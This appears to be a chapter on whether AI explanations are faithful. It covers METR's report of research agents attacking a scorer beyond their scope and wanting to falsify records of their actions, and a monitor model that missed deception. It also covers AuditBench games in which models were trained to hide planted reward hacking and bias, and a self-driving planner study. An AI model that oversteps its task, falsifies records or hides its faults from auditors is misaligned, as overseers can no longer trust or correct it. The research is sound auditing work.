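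A model's written reasoning is less reliable as a report of the computation that produced it. A model that leans towards common sentences when decoding a cipher can do so without writing that it does. The tendency might appear only as an occasional wrong letter, and a reader would have to compare many messages to notice that the wrong letters usually made the text more ordinary. The written steps could all be genuine and still omit the reason for the error. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that how convincing an explanation sounds is no guide to whether it is faithful.

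One reason to take the agents' reasoning seriously is that they wrote it before they acted. Another is that much of it was incriminating. One agent acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope", then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Many agents wanted to falsify the records of their actions, but METR did not notice any that wanted to falsify their reasoning. METR also notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought. Such training could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader.

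But the 97 agents' matching explanations are not independent evidence, because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model and all of them were reading the same message board. An agent might have written that it needed information about the scorer because others had just said so, and might have joined the attack even without that reason because everyone else was joining.

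METR also used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents, to read most of the reasoning. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively.

Researchers could test the stated motive with a controlled change to the input. They could give similar agents the same impossible tasks in a sealed simulation and truthfully tell half of them that the scorer checks only the final answer. If fear of the scorer caused the attack, the agents told this should submit the answer they have and leave other systems alone. METR couldn't run this test on the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred even its own researchers from using it.

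## Tests of whether explanations help people find and predict failures

METR could not check its account of the agents' motives against a known answer, because nobody had deliberately given the agents those motives. Researchers can create a known answer by training a fault into a model on purpose, then seeing whether others find it. They can also test whether people predict a system's behaviour better after seeing an explanation of the system. Both tests measure how useful an explanation is, but a useful explanation can still be unfaithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighter illustrates.

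### Hiding a fault for others to find

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden fault into a model, and investigators who don't know what the fault is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They gave a language model the objective of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training in ways its designers did not intend, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model discovered the objective. In another 2025 game, Jordan Taylor and colleagues used models that deliberately did badly on tests. Investigators could not identify these models just by prompting them and reading their replies.

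Games between people are hard to repeat because investigators can't play again once they know the answer, and four teams are too few to show which tools helped. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model as the investigator and gave it many more faults to find.

The researchers trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. For each behaviour, they trained some versions on 3,000 conversations that display it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had displayed the behaviour, an idea they took from Marks and colleagues.

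Many of these models confessed when asked directly. The researchers collected the confessions, had another model rewrite them to reveal nothing, and trained each version of a model in one of two ways. Versions trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) learned to imitate the rewritten replies. Those trained with KTO also learned to avoid the original confessions, which made them better at keeping the secret.

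The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it had one extra tool as well. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. With 16 runs on each model, every tool had 896 chances:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses activations | Success rate |
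|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Records of earlier automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts. Without it, the same three techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat alone. These techniques don't need activations, but they need more control over the input than an ordinary chat window gives.

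The researchers tested five tools that read or change activations, including sparse autoencoders and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model under investigation:

| Planted with | Concealed with | Change in success from the five tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | SFT | +0.9 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
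| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Although the gains and losses almost cancel out, studying activations helped in particular cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. By chatting with a version trained on documents, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed it active features related to AI governance and criticism of governments and led it to ask about AI policy. Two of the prompting techniques with a helper succeeded in 15 runs.

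The features only suggested a subject, and the investigator found the bias by asking about it. In every run, success meant producing a behavioural description, such as "opposes AI regulation". The benchmark therefore tests whether internal evidence helps someone find out what a model does wrong, not whether anyone can explain how the model comes to do it.

### Good evidence that the investigator wasted

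Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could find the right evidence without helping the investigator, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One model had learned to cheat at impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the tests' expected answers. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong hint, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

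The investigator also made poor use of behavioural evidence. Another model became wildly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and records of earlier test conversations described this behaviour, but the investigator mistook it for a tendency to please the user. The investigator never used the plain text completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

Some tools made investigations less successful because they produced convincing false leads. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions, and the investigator then spent its time looking for faults the models didn't have. On the models that were easiest to investigate, this steering lowered the success rate by 11 points.

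These results measure how well one investigator did with a tool, so they don't show that a model's activations contain less evidence about its faults than its replies do. A more capable investigator might have recognised what the contest features meant. Sheshadri and colleagues expect how they package a tool to matter less as agents improve.

### Whether planted faults are easier to find

The way researchers planted and concealed a behaviour affected the investigator's success rate more than most of the tools did. Averaged over tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and SFT, and in 22.2% on those trained with conversations and KTO. On the second group, it did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

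Text completion with a helper was the most successful tool, probably in large part because the faults were planted. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the models trained with documents and SFT. A model recently trained on 40,000 documents about its own fault is likely to write something similar when it continues raw text. When a fault arises by accident, the training data contains no such documents. Planting may also help tools that read activations, because such narrow training changes a small and readable part of a network, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge.

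A planted fault is also easy to find if the model talks about it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model mentions its planted bias and how often an investigator finds the bias by prompting alone. *Pando* (2026) therefore compares models that explain their decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. It allows the same number of questions for prompting alone as for tools that use the model's internals. When the explanations were faithful, prompting alone did at least as well as every tool that used internals. Access to internals helped only when a tool isolated the features the decision depended on.

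This makes it hard to apply the rankings to natural errors. A network that mistakes huskies for wolves because of snow in the background hasn't been trained to mention snow, so prompting might lose much of its advantage, but the tools that read activations might lose theirs too. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures a tool by how much it improves another model's predictions, also says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

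The scoring doesn't penalise false alarms. An investigator that names the right behaviour and nine wrong ones gets full marks, although a company using its list would have to check all ten. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted fault, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report a fault in a model without one. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) has a design that could measure this, because its investigator, GPT-6 Astra, examines models with and without faults and isn't told which is which.

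### A planner that decides through named concepts

A study of a self-driving car avoids the problem of planted faults because the car's errors occurred naturally. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional, rebuilt part of the car's planner so that its decisions pass through named concepts.

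The original planner receives a description of the objects around the car and considers 146 possible paths. A neural network turns each path and the scene into a vector **z**. A final layer, *R*, uses the vector to score how closely the path resembles what a human driver would do. The car follows the path with the highest score. The planner learned this scoring from 80 hours of expert driving.

The new system, the Concept-Wrapper Network or CW-Net, replaces the final layer with two others. A classifier *C* turns the vector into a short list of numbers, one for each concept, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" or "Close to cyclist". A new scoring layer, *R*′, receives only this list. For path *i*, the score changes from

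$$r_i = R(\mathbf{z}_i) \qquad\text{to}\qquad r'_i = R'\big(C(\mathbf{z}_i)\big).$$

The researchers trained the classifier to match labels on recorded scenes and trained the scoring layer to choose the same path as the original planner. They left the rest of the network unchanged. On a standard driving benchmark, the results differed from the original planner's by less than 1%. The classifier resembles a probe, except that the network has to use its output to make the decision.

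Kenny and colleagues call the concept readings "causally faithful" because the scoring layer can use nothing else, so the readings must account for its choice. But a high reading doesn't by itself explain why the planner preferred one path to another. Suppose "Approaching stopped vehicle" reads 0.8 both for a path that stops and for one that carries on, and the scoring layer adds twice the reading to each score. Both paths gain 1.6 and the choice stays the same, just as the snow could not explain why the classifier preferred "wolf" to "arctic fox". The reading explains the stop only if it adds more to the stopping path's score than to the other's. The driver saw readings only for the chosen path and so couldn't make this comparison.

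The guarantee also covers only the choice among the 146 paths, not the part of the planner that proposes them. If none of the proposed paths is good, the readings can't explain why.

### Three surprising stops

The researchers drove one of Motional's cars on a private track with a safety driver, an engineer and a researcher on board. A dashboard showed the objects the car had detected, the path it had chosen and the concept readings as percentages. The drivers thought aloud before and after considering the readings. Nobody had planned the surprising events.

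At one place, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone, and the driver thought the zone was the cause. The dashboard instead indicated "Close to another vehicle", a concept for scenes with another vehicle within three metres. When the driver steered away from some parked cars and switched self-driving back on, the reading for that concept fell and the car moved off.

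This is evidence against the zone, but moving the car changed its position relative to everything else, not only its distance to the parked cars. Removing the parked cars would have been a better test. The researchers had also used a different design in this case, in which the classifier ran alongside the original scoring layer and did not influence the decision. The classifier was therefore an ordinary probe, and its reading lacked the guarantee that Kenny and colleagues claim for the main design.

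At another place, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the reading for "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place, and its speed and the reading changed over time in almost the same way as before.

The car still stopped after the cone was removed. This refuted the driver's explanation but did not confirm the new one, because something else at that spot could also have made the car stop again. The evidence for the concept comes from the design of the scoring layer and from driving data showing that the car tended to slow down when this reading rose above 50%. A more direct test would be to replay a recording of the scene with the reading set near zero and check whether the planner still chose to stop. Even if it didn't,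 an engineer would still need to find out what the planner mistook for a stopped vehicle at that spot.

The dashboard also couldn't have supported the driver's own explanations, because the version of CW-Net used in both cases had only eight concepts, and none was for cones or pick-up zones. A high reading for some other concept was therefore weak evidence against either explanation. Most of the evidence that ruled them out came from the changes on the track, and anyone who suspected the cone could have removed it without a dashboard. The readings gave the driver a reason to doubt an explanation that seemed obvious, and an alternative to consider.

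In the remaining case, the car seemed to do everything right and reliably stopped for a cyclist, but the reading for "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this over time and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and the car stopped only because a separate safety system brakes when a collision is imminent.

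*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's own account of the work, claims that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking. The cyclist case is a counterexample. It also shows that whether we find an error depends on which output we judge. By the standard "stop for cyclists", the planner made an error but the car did not. Tests of the whole car alone would have missed the fault every time, but checking the planner's chosen paths against the cyclist's position would have revealed it. This check requires looking inside the car, but not inside the neural network.

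The driver also couldn't tell whether the low reading meant that the planner was ignoring the cyclist or that the classifier was just bad at this concept, because the classifier almost never identified cyclists correctly on recorded scenes kept out of training. Extra caution was sensible either way, but the researchers needed the later analysis to find the cause.

### Can people predict what the car will do?

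Kenny and colleagues next showed recordings of the three events to 9 drivers and engineers from Motional and 30 members of the public. After watching each event, participants chose between two possible reasons for the car's behaviour, predicted what the car would do if something in the scene were different, and rated their confidence in both answers. They then watched the same event with the concept readings and answered again.

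With the readings, 8 of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 others improved at identifying the reason. People whose understanding improved also tended to make better predictions. But the researchers counted a change in confidence in the right direction as an improvement, so some of these people may not have switched from a wrong answer to the right one. The study also had no comparison group. Participants answered the same question twice, and in between they saw a display that, in two of the three cases, practically named one of the two options.

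In a later study with a comparison group, researchers recruited 100 people and analysed answers from 99. Of these, 51 saw the concept readings and 48 saw the car's speed and steering instead. Each person watched six recordings of surprising events and six of ordinary ones. After each recording, the screen went black and the participant answered six two-option questions. Four were about what the car had perceived, one about why it acted as it did, and one about what it would do in a changed situation.

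Effects in this table are differences between the group averages, measured in standard deviations. Positive numbers favour the group with the concept readings:

| Question | Surprising events | Ordinary events |
|---|---|---|
| What is the car taking in? | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Why is it doing that? | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| What would it do if…? | 0.61 | −0.14 |

The readings helped people most in identifying what the car was detecting, the question they came closest to answering directly. The effect on prediction, a harder test, was smaller but still substantial. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with the readings would outscore one without them about two times in three.

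On ordinary events, Kenny and colleagues found no significant differences after correcting for the number of comparisons, and they conclude that the readings did no harm. That conclusion is too confident, because with groups of this size a difference of −0.51 has a *p*-value of about 0.01 before the correction. People who see concept readings may start to find hidden reasons for normal driving. A larger study could settle whether they do, which matters because most driving is ordinary.

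The recordings came from public roads in Las Vegas. For safety, a person drove while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers chose moments when the person's driving happened to resemble the planner's odd behaviour on the track. The study therefore shows that people can learn from the readings how the system works, but it is weaker evidence that they could predict what the car would do on those roads if it were driving itself.

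Neither study compared the readings with a behavioural description. The researchers wanted to compare concept-based explanations with no explanation, and people can learn little about why a car stops from speed and steering data. They could have given another group a rule from the track tests, such as "this car often stops when it is within three metres of a parked vehicle". If that group had predicted the car's behaviour equally well, the benefit would have come from knowing about the parked vehicles rather than from reading the network's internals. The readings would still be useful for discovering such a rule, but people wouldn't need to see them while driving.

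### Errors in the readings

On scenes kept out of training, the classifier detected a concept in 77% of the scenes where the concept applied, but only 23% of its detections were correct. For a concept with exactly these rates that applied in 100 scenes, the classifier would make 77 correct detections and about 258 false ones. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim in MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* that the large training set enables CW-Net to identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings.

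Kenny and colleagues reply that a wrong reading can be especially informative. If the planner can't tell a red light from a green one, that may be why it fails to stop. This is a good argument for the main design, where a false reading feeds into the decision and can cause an error. It doesn't apply to the pick-up zone, where the readings didn't affect what the car did.

It also applies only to CW-Net and not to the planner it replaced. The original scoring layer may have used information that the concepts leave out, so the two systems might fail in different scenes even though their average driving results are nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in circuits that matched a model closely on average but not on its errors. An engineer who wants to repair the original planner would have to check that it makes the same mistake.

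The researchers also chose the concepts in advance, so the readings can't reveal a cause that none of those concepts covers. They studied four concepts in detail, on one type of planner. Tomov describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps", and in simulation it avoided collisions in only 81% of runs that began from a standstill. A better planner would make fewer errors, and those errors might be harder to describe with a few familiar concepts.

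The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports, citing the researchers' project page, that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages. The driver on the track could repeat a test and think about the readings between attempts, and the online participants answered after the recording had stopped. Neither study measured whether a driver on a public road could notice an odd reading, understand it and take over before the car made its mistake.
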